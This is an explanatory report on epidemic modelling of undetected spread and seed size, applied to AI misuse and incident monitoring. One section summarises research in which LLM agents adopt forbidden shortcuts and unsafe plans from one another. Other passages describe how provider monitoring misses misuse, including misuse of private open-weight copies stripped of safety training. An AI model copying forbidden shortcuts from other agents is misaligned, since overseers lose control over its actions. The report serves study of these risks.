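# Undetected Spread and Seed Size in Outbreak Models, and What They Imply for Undetected AI Misuse

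## Background: outbreaks, AI misuse and the comparison between them

Outbreak models describe mathematically how an infection passes from person to person. Epidemiologists use them to estimate how far a disease will spread and which measures could stop it. The answers depend largely on how contagious the disease is, and partly on how long the infection spread before anyone noticed and how many people carried it by the time anyone acted.

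People also misuse AI systems for fraud, hacking, harassment and other harm. Some of that misuse goes unnoticed, and some of the people who notice it never report it. In both fields, then, people have to decide how much the response should change if harm is growing unseen. A health ministry that learns its outbreak is three months old probably needs a different plan from one that catches the first case. It is less clear that a company needs a different plan when it learns that fraudsters have used its AI model for three months.

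The recent Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo spread undetected before officials declared it on 15 May 2026. In August the World Health Organization (WHO) said that genetic sequencing put its start in February, according to Bagalwa and Banchereau's *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026). Health workers had mistaken some early cases for malaria or typhoid, and laboratories had at first tested for a more common kind of Ebola. In July a WHO official said that most new cases came from unknown chains of transmission, according to WPLG's *Majority of new Ebola cases are ‘from unknown chains of transmission’* (2026). There were 4,200 confirmed cases in August, and WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists 7,890 as of 23 September.

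### The terms, in one small outbreak

Suppose a traveller brings an infection to a town, and each infected person infects two others a week later and then recovers. The *reproduction number* (R) is the average number of new infections that one infection causes, so here R is 2. An outbreak grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. The UK Health Security Agency's *The R value and growth rate* (2022) gives a final estimate of 1.0 to 1.2 for COVID-19 in England, which means that ten infected people would infect ten to twelve more.

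R doesn't measure how fast a disease spreads. Two diseases can both have an R of 2 even if one takes days to pass from person to person and the other takes years. The *growth rate* (r) is the exponential rate at which cases increase. *The growth rate of COVID-19*, an article in the mathematics magazine Plus, explains that it works like compound interest. A rate of 0.01 a day means about 1% more cases each day, but a rate of 0.35 means about 42% more, because the growth compounds within the day (e^0.35 − 1 ≈ 0.42). The *doubling time* is 0.693 divided by r, so at 0.35 a day cases double in about two days. In the town they double every seven days, so r is about 0.1 a day.

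New infections in the town run 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, one step a week. A doctor recognises the first case on day 28, so the *detection lag*, the time from the first event to the first detection, is 28 days. The doctor tells the health office, the office finds staff, and the staff start work on day 35. That extra week is the *action delay* (D), the time from detection to an effective response, including the time taken to tell those who can act. By then 32 people carry the infection, so the *seed size* (n), the number of infections present when control begins, is 32. (In the everyday sense, the seed was the traveller.) R does not capture this number either. The UK Health Security Agency illustrates this with two epidemics that both have an R of 1, one with 1,000 people currently infected and one with 100,000.

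*Detection probability* (p) is the chance that someone who keeps records ever notices a given infection. If the town's doctors eventually recognise one infection in ten, p is 0.1. The *reporting rate* is the share of all events up to a given date that appear in the records by that date. By day 35 the town has had 63 infections. If the records hold three of them, the reporting rate is about 5%, which is lower than p because some people infected this week will not see a doctor until next week. The *hidden population* is the current infections that nobody has detected. If the three recorded patients have all recovered, it includes all 32 current infections.

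*Containment* means stopping spread by finding and isolating individual cases. In the town, staff would ring everyone a patient had met and ask them to stay at home. Closing every school would not be containment, because it applies to everyone, infected or not. In the Congo outbreak, WHO said that health workers quickly found and contained the cases that turned up outside the affected region, but its regional director told reporters that inside the region "we are chasing the virus".

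Public health practice already separates detection lag from action delay. Resolve to Save Lives' *The 7-1-7 target* describes a standard that the organisation developed and that WHO and the World Bank have adopted. According to Global Health Now (2026), the standard allows seven days from the first case to detection, one day from detection to notifying the authorities, and seven days from notification to completing the early response. In this report's terms, that is a detection lag of seven days and an action delay of eight. Across 41 outbreaks in five countries, 54% met the target for detection, 71% for notification and 49% for early response, and only about one in four met all three. Faster detection alone would have left many of those outbreaks short of the standard. The distinction also matters when reading news reports, because a declaration comes some time after the first detection.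 The three months between the start of the Congo outbreak and its declaration are therefore longer than the detection lag.

### Misuse, accidents and who notices them

An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm, whether or not anyone intended the harm. *AI misuse* is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm. For example, users of the forum 4chan misused a speech model from the company ElevenLabs in 2023 to make hateful and violent imitations of celebrities' voices. A chatbot's failure to discourage a suicidal user from self-harm is an incident but usually not misuse, because normally nobody meant it to happen.

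*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) similarly divides cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,200 incidents and near misses, into intentional and unintentional harm. Intentional harm includes harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. Unintentional harm includes AI failures, failures of human oversight, and harm from putting a working system into the wrong setting. Hoffmann counts a case as misuse only if the developer did not intend the harm, so an app built to produce fake nude images of real women is "harm by design" instead. That distinction helps a regulator decide whether to pursue the developer or the user, but it matters less for a question about unseen harm. This report therefore counts both categories as misuse once someone uses the system to hurt another person.

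*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, instead defines misuse by the system's intended purpose. Its coding rules, which take their terms from the European Union's AI Act, class an incident as misuse if someone used the system in a way that did not fit the provider's intended purpose, even if the system worked as designed. Coders then record whether the misuser was the organisation deploying the system, one of its users, or an outsider such as a fraudster. Both schemes leave doubtful cases. Hoffmann points out that intent is a spectrum, with negligence and recklessness in the middle, and treats edge cases as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. That default is reasonable, but it will tend to lower any count of deliberate harm.

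The distinction matters here mainly because people who misuse AI have reason to hide it. A fraudster, for example, can change methods after losing an account, while a faulty loan-scoring model will repeat the same error until someone checks. A method that works for estimating the number of undetected errors of that kind may fail badly for fraud.

Several groups might notice misuse, and each sees a different part of it. The *provider*, the company that runs a model and can see how its customers use it, has the earliest view. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual layers of monitoring: automatic filters that screen requests and answers as they happen, slower and more thorough checks on whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs. Providers do find misusers. For example, Microsoft and OpenAI have reported that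 state-sponsored hackers from North Korea, Iran, Russia and China used ChatGPT for phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or access).

But a provider sees the request and often not the harm. A developer may see its model helping someone towards a weapon without seeing what that person does next. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found this problem in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, when they ran ten real incidents and variants of them through a set of reporting criteria. A victim who sends money after a call from a cloned voice knows about the loss, but may not know that the voice was artificial and almost certainly doesn't know which model produced it. The police hear about the fraud if the victim reports it, and journalists hear about it if the story is striking enough. The AI Incident Database depends largely on journalists. Sidhu and colleagues note that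 no single actor can see all the potential signs of harm. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were faults in running services, so the figure doesn't measure the share of misuse that monitors miss.

All of this assumes that a provider can monitor how the model is used. A model such as ChatGPT stays on the company's computers and each request passes through them, so the company can keep logs, refuse a request or close an account. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour) are public. Anyone with suitable hardware can download them, remove the safety training and run the model privately. The developer receives no logs, has no account to close and cannot recall the copies. Some companies run open-weight models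 as a service and can monitor their own customers, but a misuser can avoid them by running a private copy. The first chance to detect misuse of a private copy usually comes when it causes harm.

The unit counted in an outbreak is an infected person, but AI misuse has no settled unit. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. For example, Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised or otherwise non-consensual fake images an hour at the peak of one episode. That could be counted as one incident, as thousands of events, or as a separate campaign for each person making the images. In this report, seed size for misuse means the number of active campaigns, because campaigns, like infections, can continue if responders don't stop them.

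### Epidemiology applied to AI so far

Applying epidemiology to AI harms is a recent idea, and most of the work concerns surveillance, or how to detect and measure harm. The phrase "AI epidemiology" comes from *AI Epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, December 2025), which proposes studying large models' outputs statistically because nobody can yet fully explain how the models arrive at them. Its precedent is research on smoking. In the 1950s, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill linked cigarettes to lung cancer by comparing patients and following 34,439 doctors, and governments acted on such evidence before biologists had worked out the molecular mechanism.

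In the proposed system, software records what an AI system recommends to a professional such as a doctor or a loan officer. It scores each recommendation for risk, accuracy and agreement with the institution's guidelines, and notes whether the professional overrode it. The scores are meant to predict harm in the way that cholesterol and blood pressure predict heart attacks. A loan officer might see a warning that a recommendation resembles 500 earlier ones that experts rejected. Tempest-Walters tried a version of the scoring on 19 published rheumatology cases, using a language model as the judge. Scores for agreement with guidelines and with medical evidence were fairly stable between two runs (intraclass correlations of 0.83 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement). No one has yet tested whether low scores predict harm to patients.

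A more basic limit for misuse is that the proposal relies on a competent professional who reviews the output and wants it to be right. That check is missing when someone writes phishing messages, because the only reviewer is the person who wants them to work. The proposal also doesn't involve contagion, so it has no R and no seed size, and it belongs with the epidemiology of smoking and heart disease rather than with outbreak control. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) belongs there too, since it treats AI as an exposure comparable to air pollution and considers how to measure its effects on health.

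Two other papers deal more directly with response. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates the amount of harm per use from the amount of use, and gives a broad instruction for each combination of trends. If both are rising, for instance, it calls for urgent attention and possibly regulation. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pairs phases in the life of a harm with example measures. Both papers base the response on the trend or phase, and neither treats how long the harm went unseen as a separate factor.

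Pandemic planning has supplied a second set of ideas, about who must be told. WHO requires countries to report certain diseases, such as smallpox, however few cases there are, and Gomez and colleagues would apply the same rule to events such as the theft of a model's weights. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) draws on the fixed deadlines in the same international regulations. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses* recommends that American policymakers use pandemic preparedness as a model for handling AI threats. Rules of this kind could shorten the action delay, but they do not specify what people should do once they receive a warning.

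The work that goes furthest into outbreak dynamics is about AI systems rather than people. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) consider groups of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own and can exchange messages. One agent finds a forbidden shortcut, others pick it up, and the behaviour spreads if agents adopt it faster than it is corrected. In their tests, agents did harm in 0–5% of normal tasks, but in 40–95% when they inherited an unsafe plan already under way. The tests did not produce a self-sustaining outbreak. Wu and colleagues recommend training agents to resist and recover, and cutting the channels between them. The paper uses seeds and contagion to argue about response, but it does not address how the balance between these two defences should shift when the problem has gone unnoticed for longer. It also studies agents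 that pick up unsafe plans from other agents, which is different from a person misusing a model.

### Lag, reporting rate and hidden population

Three quantities can be used to compare outbreaks with AI misuse. The first is detection lag. For AI misuse, it must be defined for a particular observer, because a provider may spot a campaign in its first week while the public learns of it a year later. The second is the reporting rate, which depends on whose records are used, since a provider's internal files and a public database can give very different figures for the same month. The third is the hidden population, which for AI misuse means the misuse that nobody has detected. Nobody can count it directly, so any figure for it is an estimate that depends on assumptions about detection lag, the reporting rate and growth.

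Knowing the detection lag, the reporting rate or the number of unrecorded infections does not tell us the other two. One alert doctor can end the detection lag by identifying the second case, while other doctors continue to miss 90% of infections. At a reporting rate of 5%, about 60 infections go unrecorded in a town that has had 63, compared with 9,500 in a city that has had 10,000.

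## How the number of early infections affects the chance of containment

Some outbreaks end before anyone acts, because many infected people pass the disease to nobody. An outbreak that starts with one infection often dies out this way, but one that starts with forty is much less likely to. The number of initial infections, called the seed size, therefore affects the odds of containment even when the control measures are the same, and a model called a *branching process* shows by how much.

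In a branching process, each infected person infects a random number of others, each of whom does the same. The main assumptions, set out in *Moving beyond averages* (Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and Getz, 2006), are that the supply of people to infect never runs out and that the number one person infects is independent of the number anyone else infects. These assumptions are reasonable for a young outbreak in a large population, but less so if the early cases all work in one hospital.

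### The chance that a chain dies out

Suppose half of infected people infect nobody and the other half infect three people each. R is then 1.5, so on average the outbreak grows. Let q be the probability that the chain of infections started by one person eventually dies out. Half the time it dies out at once. The other half, it leads to three new chains, and the probability that all three die out is q³. So q = 0.5 + 0.5q³.

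This equation has two solutions between 0 and 1, which are 1 and about 0.62. The smaller one is correct, because the probability that the chain has ended rises with each generation towards 0.62 but never passes it. The probability that the first person infects nobody is 0.5. The probability that the chain has ended by the next generation is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5³, or about 0.56, and by the generation after that it is 0.59.

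The same reasoning works for any disease. If p₀ is the probability that a person infects nobody, p₁ the probability of infecting one other person, and so on, then the right-hand side of the equation becomes g(q) = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + … The function g is the *generating function* of the number of secondary cases, and q is the smallest solution of q = g(q). If n people are infected at the start, the outbreak ends only if all n chains die out, which has probability qⁿ because the chains are independent.

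One common version of the model assumes that everyone transmits at the same rate but that some people stay infectious much longer than others. Its generating function is g(s) = 1/(1 + R(1 − s)), and when R is above 1 the smallest solution is simply q = 1/R. (Lloyd-Smith and colleagues print 1 − 1/R at this point, but that is the probability that the chain survives.)

If tracing and isolation have cut R to 1.2, still slightly above 1, each chain dies out with probability 1/1.2, or 0.83. With five seeds, the probability that the whole outbreak dies out is 0.83⁵, or about 40%. With 20 seeds it is 2.6%, and with 40 it is 0.07%. The staff are doing equally good work in all three cases, but with five seeds they have a fair chance of being lucky, while with 40 they will almost certainly have to reduce R further.

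Hartfield and Alizon (2013), in *Introducing the Outbreak Threshold in Epidemiology*, calculate how many infections make an outbreak nearly certain. The chance of extinction falls below any chosen level c once there are more than −ln(c)/ln(R) infections. For a 1% chance, that means about 94 infections if R is 1.05, 25 if R is 1.2, and only five if R is 2.5. At an R of 2.5, it hardly matters whether an outbreak has 20 seeds or 40, because the chance of extinction is close to zero in both cases. At 1.05, the chance is 38% from 20 seeds and 14% from 40. So in this model, differences in seed size of this order matter most when control has brought R down to just above 1.

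Hartfield and Alizon also adjust the threshold to account for incomplete records. If doctors detect one infection in ten, 25 infections will appear as two or three cases, so an outbreak can be almost certain to continue while it still looks small.

The arithmetic applies to infected travellers too, since each arrival can start another chain of infection. *Introduced cases, spread of infection in a community and travel control measures* (2026) simulates one place exporting cases to another, with an R of 1.5 in both. Quarantine substantially reduced the share of people infected in the second place only if it was very strict (cutting transmission by more than about 80%) and began when the first place had detected few cases. If it began later, an infected traveller had probably already arrived or would get past it.

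### Superspreading

Many diseases spread much less evenly than this. When SARS, a severe respiratory disease, reached Singapore in 2003, the first reported patient infected at least 21 others, according to Hartfield and Alizon. Epidemiologists call this *superspreading* and usually describe it with a *negative binomial* distribution with average R and dispersion k. A smaller k means that fewer people cause most of the infections. When k is 1, this is the distribution that gives q = 1/R.

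The generating function is now g(s) = (1 + (R/k)(1 − s))⁻ᵏ, and q = g(q) generally has to be solved numerically. With R = 2.5 and k = 0.16 (the estimate for SARS), q is about 0.795. With the same R and k = 1, q would be 0.4. q is higher when k is 0.16 because about 64% of infected people infect nobody, compared with 29% when k is 1, so most chains end before they reach a superspreader.

Five seeds would all die out by chance about 32% of the time at the lower k, compared with 1% at the higher k. But 20 seeds would all die out only 1% of the time even at the lower k, so superspreading gives little protection once there are a few dozen infections. *Epidemic Risk*, a guide to software for these calculations, has a milder example with an R of 2.35 and a k of 0.5, in which the chance of a large outbreak is 42% from one introduction, 66% from two and 93% from five.

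There is good evidence that the negative binomial describes real outbreaks. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues compared it with a model in which everyone is equally infectious, using eight datasets on diseases such as smallpox, SARS and Ebola. The number of superspreading events fell outside the range expected from the simpler model in five of the datasets, but within the negative binomial's range in all eight. For COVID-19, *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* puts k at about 0.1, with a likely range of 0.05 to 0.2, which would mean roughly 10% of infected people caused 80% of the spread.

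Superspreading has two other effects that matter when judging an outbreak from its first known cases. First, many introductions die out unnoticed. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues calculate that a disease with an R of about 3 would cause a major outbreak after roughly 95% of its jumps from animals to people if everyone were equally infectious, but after only about 25% if k were 0.16. Second, the outbreaks that survive grow explosively, because they usually include a superspreader who was infected early.

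It also matters how control reduces R. Suppose that R starts at 2.5 with a k of 0.16, and that a health department wants to bring it down to 1.2. It could cut everyone's transmission by 52%, for example by limiting gatherings. Or it could find 52% of infected people at random and isolate them completely. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues prove that the second method always gives a better chance of extinction for the same R. Their formulas give these results:

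| Chance that the outbreak dies out when R is 1.2 | 5 seeds | 20 seeds | 40 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unusual superspreading (k = 1) | 40% | 2.6% | 0.07% |
| Superspreading (k = 0.16), everyone's transmission cut by 52% | 78% | 37% | 14% |
| Superspreading (k = 0.16), 52% of infected people isolated | 89% | 63% | 39% |

This is because full isolation stops many people, including some superspreaders, from infecting anyone, while a general cut leaves every superspreader causing about half their usual number of infections. With an R of 1.2 and 20 seeds, containment is therefore very unlikely in one version of the model and more likely than not in another. How many seeds are too many depends on k as well as R, and in a new outbreak nobody knows k very well. If isolation fails, the remaining outbreak will also tend to grow more explosively than it would have after a general cut.

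Hartfield and Alizon calculated how many infections it took in two real outbreaks for the chance of natural extinction to fall below 0.1%. For the smallpox outbreak that escaped from a Birmingham laboratory in 1966, with an estimated R of 1.6 and k of 0.65, the threshold was about nine infections, but doctors did not recognise the disease until around the 45th case. When smallpox escaped in the city again in 1978, staff quickly isolated the first patient and the only person that patient had infected, and it spread no further. For SARS in Singapore, the threshold was about 27 infections. Doctors had detected 57 cases by the time strict controls began on 22 March 2003, although some of those patients may no longer have been infectious.

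These thresholds assume that R stays constant, so containment is still possible after an outbreak passes one. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* notes that SARS eventually died out after contact tracing and other measures. Beyond the threshold, responders can no longer expect the outbreak to die out by chance and have to get R below 1.

### When R is below 1

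If control brings R below 1 and keeps it there, q is 1. Then qⁿ is also 1, and the outbreak will die out whether it began with five infections or 5,000.

When R is below 1, seed size still affects how many people are infected. The n seeds infect nR people on average, who infect nR², and so on. The expected total, including the seeds, is n + nR + nR² + … = n/(1 − R). With an R of 0.8, five seeds lead to an average of 25 infections and 40 seeds lead to 200. Doubling the seeds only doubles the expected total, whereas at an R of 1.2 the chance of extinction falls steeply as seeds are added.

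Kucharski (2024), in *Controlling minor outbreaks is necessary to prepare for major pandemics*, cites estimates of R between 0.1 and 0.25 for household clusters of H5N1 bird flu in Indonesia from 2005 to 2009. At those values, each person who caught the virus from a bird would lead to an average of only 1.1 to 1.3 human cases, including their own.

An outbreak with more seeds also takes longer to end. At an R of 0.8, the expected number of new infections drops below one after about eight generations with five seeds and about 17 with 40. Seed size will therefore affect the results of a study that counts outbreaks as contained only if they end by a fixed date, even when R is below 1.

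### The 2020 simulations of COVID-19

The best-known study of seed size and containment comes from the first weeks of COVID-19. In *Feasibility of Controlling COVID-19 Outbreaks by Isolation of Cases and Contacts*, Hellewell and colleagues (2020) asked whether health workers could stop a new outbreak just by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. According to the page for the model's software, *{ringbp}*, on the public archive CRAN, they built on an earlier Ebola model in which health workers vaccinated the people around each case.

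In the simulations, each patient could infect a random number of people, with an average of 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 and a k of 0.16. Each potential infection had a date and occurred only if the infector was not yet in isolation. Tracers found each contact with a fixed probability. Traced contacts went into isolation as soon as symptoms began. Untraced contacts went into isolation some time after symptoms began, with an average delay of 3.8 days in the short version and 9.1 days in the long one. Either none or 10% of infections were *subclinical*, meaning too mild to notice. People with subclinical infections never went into isolation, and tracers missed everyone they infected.

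Hellewell and colleagues started their simulated outbreaks with 5, 20 or 40 cases and ran 1,000 simulations of each scenario. They counted an outbreak as controlled if it produced no new infections between weeks 12 and 16, and as uncontrolled if it reached 5,000 cases. Starting numbers of roughly this size are plausible. In *Infectious Disease Horizon in Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2026), for example, control starts at the average time of detection, when there are 39 infections.

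The baseline scenario had an R of 2.5 before control, 20 initial cases, the short delay, 15% of transmission before symptoms and no subclinical infections. Tracing 80% of contacts controlled 89% of these outbreaks. When R was 1.5, tracing fewer than 50% of contacts was enough to control most outbreaks in most scenarios. Controlling most outbreaks required tracing more than 70% of contacts when R was 2.5 and more than 90% when it was 3.5.

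Seed size had a large effect. With five initial cases, the chance of control was above 50% even with modest tracing, and above 40% with no tracing. Much of that 40% was luck, since under the formula for superspreading, five chains have a 32% chance of all dying out without any control measures. With 40 initial cases, tracing 80% of contacts controlled fewer than 80% of outbreaks.

Two other changes reduced the chance of containment more. With 20 initial cases and 80% of contacts traced, the long delay before isolation cut the share of controlled outbreaks from 89% to 31%. Making 10% of infections subclinical cut it from 89% to 37%.

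The qⁿ rule helps explain why. The simulated chains did not compete for tracers, so the rule still applies if q is the chance that one chain ends in time. An 89% chance of control with 20 seeds implies a q of about 0.994. Forty seeds should then give 0.89², or 79%, which fits the reported result. The long delay lowers q only to about 0.943, but this small drop has a large effect when all 20 chains have to end. By the same rule, a large seed is much more dangerous when the response is slow. Going from 5 seeds to 40 would lower the chance of control from 97% to 79% with the short delay, and from 75% to 10% with the long one.

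### Undetected seeds and undetected spread

Hellewell and colleagues chose 5, 20 and 40 initial cases to represent newly detected outbreaks of different sizes. The software's current manual, by Hellewell, Abbott and colleagues (2026), *Package {ringbp}*, specifies that tracing has missed all the initial cases. But those with symptoms still go into isolation after the usual delay, so health workers find them. Infections that nobody ever notices enter the model through the subclinical share, which applies to new cases for as long as the outbreak lasts. Calling the initial cases "undetected seeds" would therefore confuse the effect of outbreak size with the effect of unnoticed infections.

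A rough calculation separates the two. Suppose that, in the baseline with 80% tracing, nobody ever notices any of the 20 initial cases, but every later case has symptoms. Each initial case then infects an average of 2.5 people, because nothing stops it. Each of those people starts a chain like that of an ordinary initial case, which ends in time with probability 0.994. Putting 0.994 into the generating function gives a probability of about 0.986 that the whole chain from one unnoticed initial case ends in time. The probability that all 20 chains do so is 0.986²⁰, or about 76%.

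Having 20 undetected initial infections lowers the chance of control from 89% to about 76%, while missing one infection in ten throughout the outbreak lowers it to 37%. This comparison holds only if tracers find most later contacts. It also treats the number of initial infections as fixed, although a long undetected period would usually produce more. Still, it suggests that an undetected start is less alarming than continuing to miss much of the outbreak.

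### Limits of the model and later evidence

Hellewell and colleagues did not limit how many contacts tracers could handle. Many of the simulated outbreaks had 25 to 100 symptomatic cases in their worst week, and 100 cases with 20 contacts each would mean tracing 2,000 people. Real teams can run out of staff, and then q falls as n rises and the qⁿ rule is too optimistic. The simulations also assumed that isolation stopped all transmission and that every patient with symptoms eventually came forward. Later evidence on COVID-19 pointed to more spread from people without symptoms than the study assumed.

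At least one simplification made the results too pessimistic. In the model, contacts stayed free until they had symptoms, but many countries later told contacts to quarantine at once. The current software can include quarantine, imperfect tests and transmission after isolation. According to the release notes on CRAN, version 1.0.0, from June 2026, fixed an error that let the same person infect others in several generations, and users should expect different results. This error may or may not have affected the 2020 percentages, so the large differences between scenarios are more reliable than the exact figures.

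Later models mostly agree that tracing can work but that unseen infections limit it. *Quantifying H5N1 outbreak potential and control effectiveness in high-risk agricultural populations* (Avkan, Gokool and colleagues, 2025) simulated bird flu spreading from a single infected person, using survey data on the contacts of people who work with birds. With an R of 1.1, 40% of infections without symptoms and 40% of contacts traced, tracing and self-isolation cut the average outbreak from 41 cases to 7. The benefit shrank as the share of infections without symptoms rose. *On limits of contact tracing in epidemic control* (Piasecki, Mucha and Rosińska, 2021) fitted a model to the early epidemic in Poland. It estimated that tracing had prevented between 50% and more than 90% of cases, depending on what share of infections doctors had diagnosed, but concluded that tracing could not have controlled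 the epidemic without social distancing.

Evidence from real outbreaks is weaker. *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19*, a systematic review, covered 18 modelling and 14 observational studies. The models consistently showed that prompt and thorough tracing could stop the disease. The reviewers cautiously concluded that health workers have two to three days from a patient's first symptoms to isolate the patient and quarantine at least 80% of contacts. The observational studies also linked tracing with better control, but the reviewers rated that evidence as very low certainty. Places that traced well often did other things well, so it is hard to know how much of their success was due to tracing.

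The most direct test of the qⁿ rule comes from British universities in autumn 2020, when some students arriving from around the country brought COVID-19 with them. *SARS-CoV-2 infection in UK university students* compares the expected number of infected arrivals at each university with whether it later had an outbreak, defined as at least 200 cases. The pattern broadly fitted the rule, with a q of 0.958 per infected arrival. That implies a 19% chance of an outbreak from five infected students, 58% from 20 and 82% from 40.

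This supports the idea that more seeds make an outbreak more likely, but the value of q is less certain. It rises to 0.979 if an outbreak is defined as 400 cases instead of 200, which lowers the chance that 40 infected students start an outbreak to 57%. Universities with more infected arrivals also tend to be bigger, and a bigger university can reach 200 cases more easily, so some of the apparent effect of seed size may come from university size.

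## How an outbreak grows before it is seen

Hellewell and colleagues chose to start their simulations with 5, 20 or 40 infections. In a real outbreak, the number of infections when someone first detects the outbreak depends on how likely doctors are to notice each infection, how long they take, and how fast the disease spreads in the meantime. Rough values for these three things are enough to estimate that number.

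### The size at first detection

Suppose doctors eventually detect 5% of infections, so p is 0.05. They might detect the first infected person, or they might miss the first fifty. On average there will be 1/p infections, in this case 20, up to and including the first that doctors will detect, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. This count follows a *geometric distribution*, in which the probability that the first m infections all escape detection is (1 − p)ᵐ.

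Detection also takes time. The twentieth person has to fall ill, see a doctor and wait for a test result, and the disease keeps spreading meanwhile. If this delay lasts d days and the outbreak grows at rate r, the total grows by a factor of e^(rd). With a doubling time of one week and a delay of two weeks, the outbreak quadruples, from 20 infections to 80. So:

infections at first detection ≈ (1/p) × e^(rd)

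The delay d is the time from one person's infection to that person's detection. It is only the last part of the detection lag, which starts with the outbreak's first infection.

Poor surveillance can make an outbreak much larger at first detection without making it much older. If p falls from 5% to 0.5%, the outbreak will be ten times larger when someone detects it. An outbreak that doubles every week takes only about 23 more days to grow that much.

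The rule applies to outbreaks that keep growing, not to chains that die out by chance, and it treats p and r as constant. It slightly overstates the size because someone who caught the disease later may get a diagnosis sooner.

### A check against the Alpha variant

Czuppon, Schertzer and colleagues (2021), in *The stochastic dynamics of early epidemics*, simulated the early spread of Alpha, a more contagious variant of the COVID-19 virus. The first known sample came from the UK and dates from 20 September 2020. Laboratories could identify Alpha only by sequencing the virus's genome, and they sequenced about 4.2% of reported cases. Czuppon and colleagues assumed that testing picked up about 25% of infections. The probability that a laboratory would identify a given Alpha infection was therefore 0.25 × 0.042, or about 1 in 95.

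The simulations used an R of 1.5 and an average of 5.5 days between one infection and the next in a chain of transmission. At those values, the outbreak grows at a rate of about 0.076 a day and doubles every nine days. The average delay from infection to sampling was seven days, during which the outbreak would grow by a factor of e^(0.076 × 7), or 1.70. The rule therefore predicts 95 × 1.70, or about 162 infections at first detection, compared with an average of 159 in the simulations.

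This agreement shows that two short steps can replace 10,000 simulated outbreaks. It doesn't confirm that there really were about 160 infections, because the rule and the simulations share the same assumptions.

Cluster sizes at first detection vary widely around the average. The standard deviation in the simulations was 158, almost as large as the average, and 5% of the simulated clusters had more than 476 infections. We would expect this from a geometric distribution. With a p of 1.05%, there is a 5% chance that the first 284 infections all escape detection, and growth during the delay turns 284 into about 480. By the same arithmetic, half of all such clusters would have fewer than about 112 infections at first detection, and one in twenty would have fewer than nine. Even officials who know p, r and d exactly can't tell from their first detected case whether there are a handful of infections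 or several hundred.

These figures count everyone infected so far, while seed size counts only people who are still infected. In a steadily growing outbreak, the share of infections that began within the last a days is 1 − e^(−ra). If each infection lasts ten days, about 53% of the 162 people, or 86, would still be infected at first detection.

### Dating the first infection

Czuppon and colleagues estimated that Alpha had spread for about 46 days (standard deviation 19.5) before the first sample, which puts the first infection in early August 2020. A simple calculation gives a slightly longer lag of about 54 days. If each generation of infections is 1.5 times the size of the last and comes 5.5 days later, one infection grows to a total of 95 in about 47 days, and the wait for sampling adds about 7 more. The simulations gave a shorter lag partly because they included only clusters that survived,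 which tend to be those that grew quickly at the start by chance.

In *Using early detection data to estimate the date of emergence* (Jijón, Czuppon and colleagues, 2024), three of the same researchers fitted a similar model to 406 sequenced Alpha samples instead of one. They also raised R to 1.9 and allowed for superspreading. They estimated the lag at about 30 days, with a 95% range of 10 to 60, and dated the first infection to around 21 August.

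The 405 extra samples contributed little to the change. When Jijón and colleagues reran the older method on the single first sample, with the new R and superspreading, they got almost the same date as with the extra samples. Most of the revision therefore came from new assumptions about how Alpha spread. An independent estimate from genomes put the samples' most recent common ancestor about a week later still, which is plausible because a common ancestor can be more recent than the first infection.

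The revision also raised the implied size of the outbreak at first detection by almost 40%, even though it cut the estimated lag by a third. With an R of 1.9, the growth rate is about 0.12 a day, so the outbreak grows by a factor of about 2.4 in the seven days before sampling, rather than 1.7. The rule then gives about 225 infections, up from 162. A lag is therefore of little use for estimating seed size without the growth rate.

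### How delay lowers the reporting rate

As in the town example, the reporting rate falls below p because the newest infections haven't been recorded yet. In a fast-growing outbreak, the newest infections make up a large share of the total. Czuppon and colleagues calculate that with an R of 2.9, their figure for uncontrolled COVID-19, 30% of all infections to date would have happened in the last two days.

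If detection takes d days, today's records can include only infections that had already happened d days ago, when the outbreak was smaller by a factor of e^(rd). Doctors will have detected a share p of those. So, while the outbreak grows steadily:

reporting rate ≈ p × e^(−rd)

Jijón and colleagues also modelled the first weeks of COVID-19 in Wuhan, with an R of 2.5 and a detection probability of 15%. The average delay was 6.5 days and the growth rate works out at about 0.18 a day, so the formula gives a reporting rate of 4.7%. In the simulations, about 63,400 people had been infected by 19 January 2020, when the dataset reached its 3,072nd case. The recorded cases made up about 5% of those infections, although doctors would eventually detect 15%.

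The same thing happened in the Alpha model on a smaller scale. Jijón and colleagues set p at 1%, but detected cases made up only 0.48% of infections by November 2020.

Confusing the two percentages leads to large errors. Dividing the 3,072 cases seen in Wuhan by a p of 15% gives about 20,500 infections, roughly a third of the model's estimate. Multiplying by e^(rd), or about 3.2, corrects the figure to roughly 65,500.

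The figure of 63,400 is only as reliable as the 15% detection probability, which Jijón and colleagues took from earlier research and which they note is hard to estimate early in an outbreak. The 3,072 cases were also reconstructed later. The dataset arranges patients by the date their symptoms began, and doctors diagnosed many of them only in retrospect. Fewer cases would have been on record on 19 January itself, so the true reporting rate that day would also have been lower.

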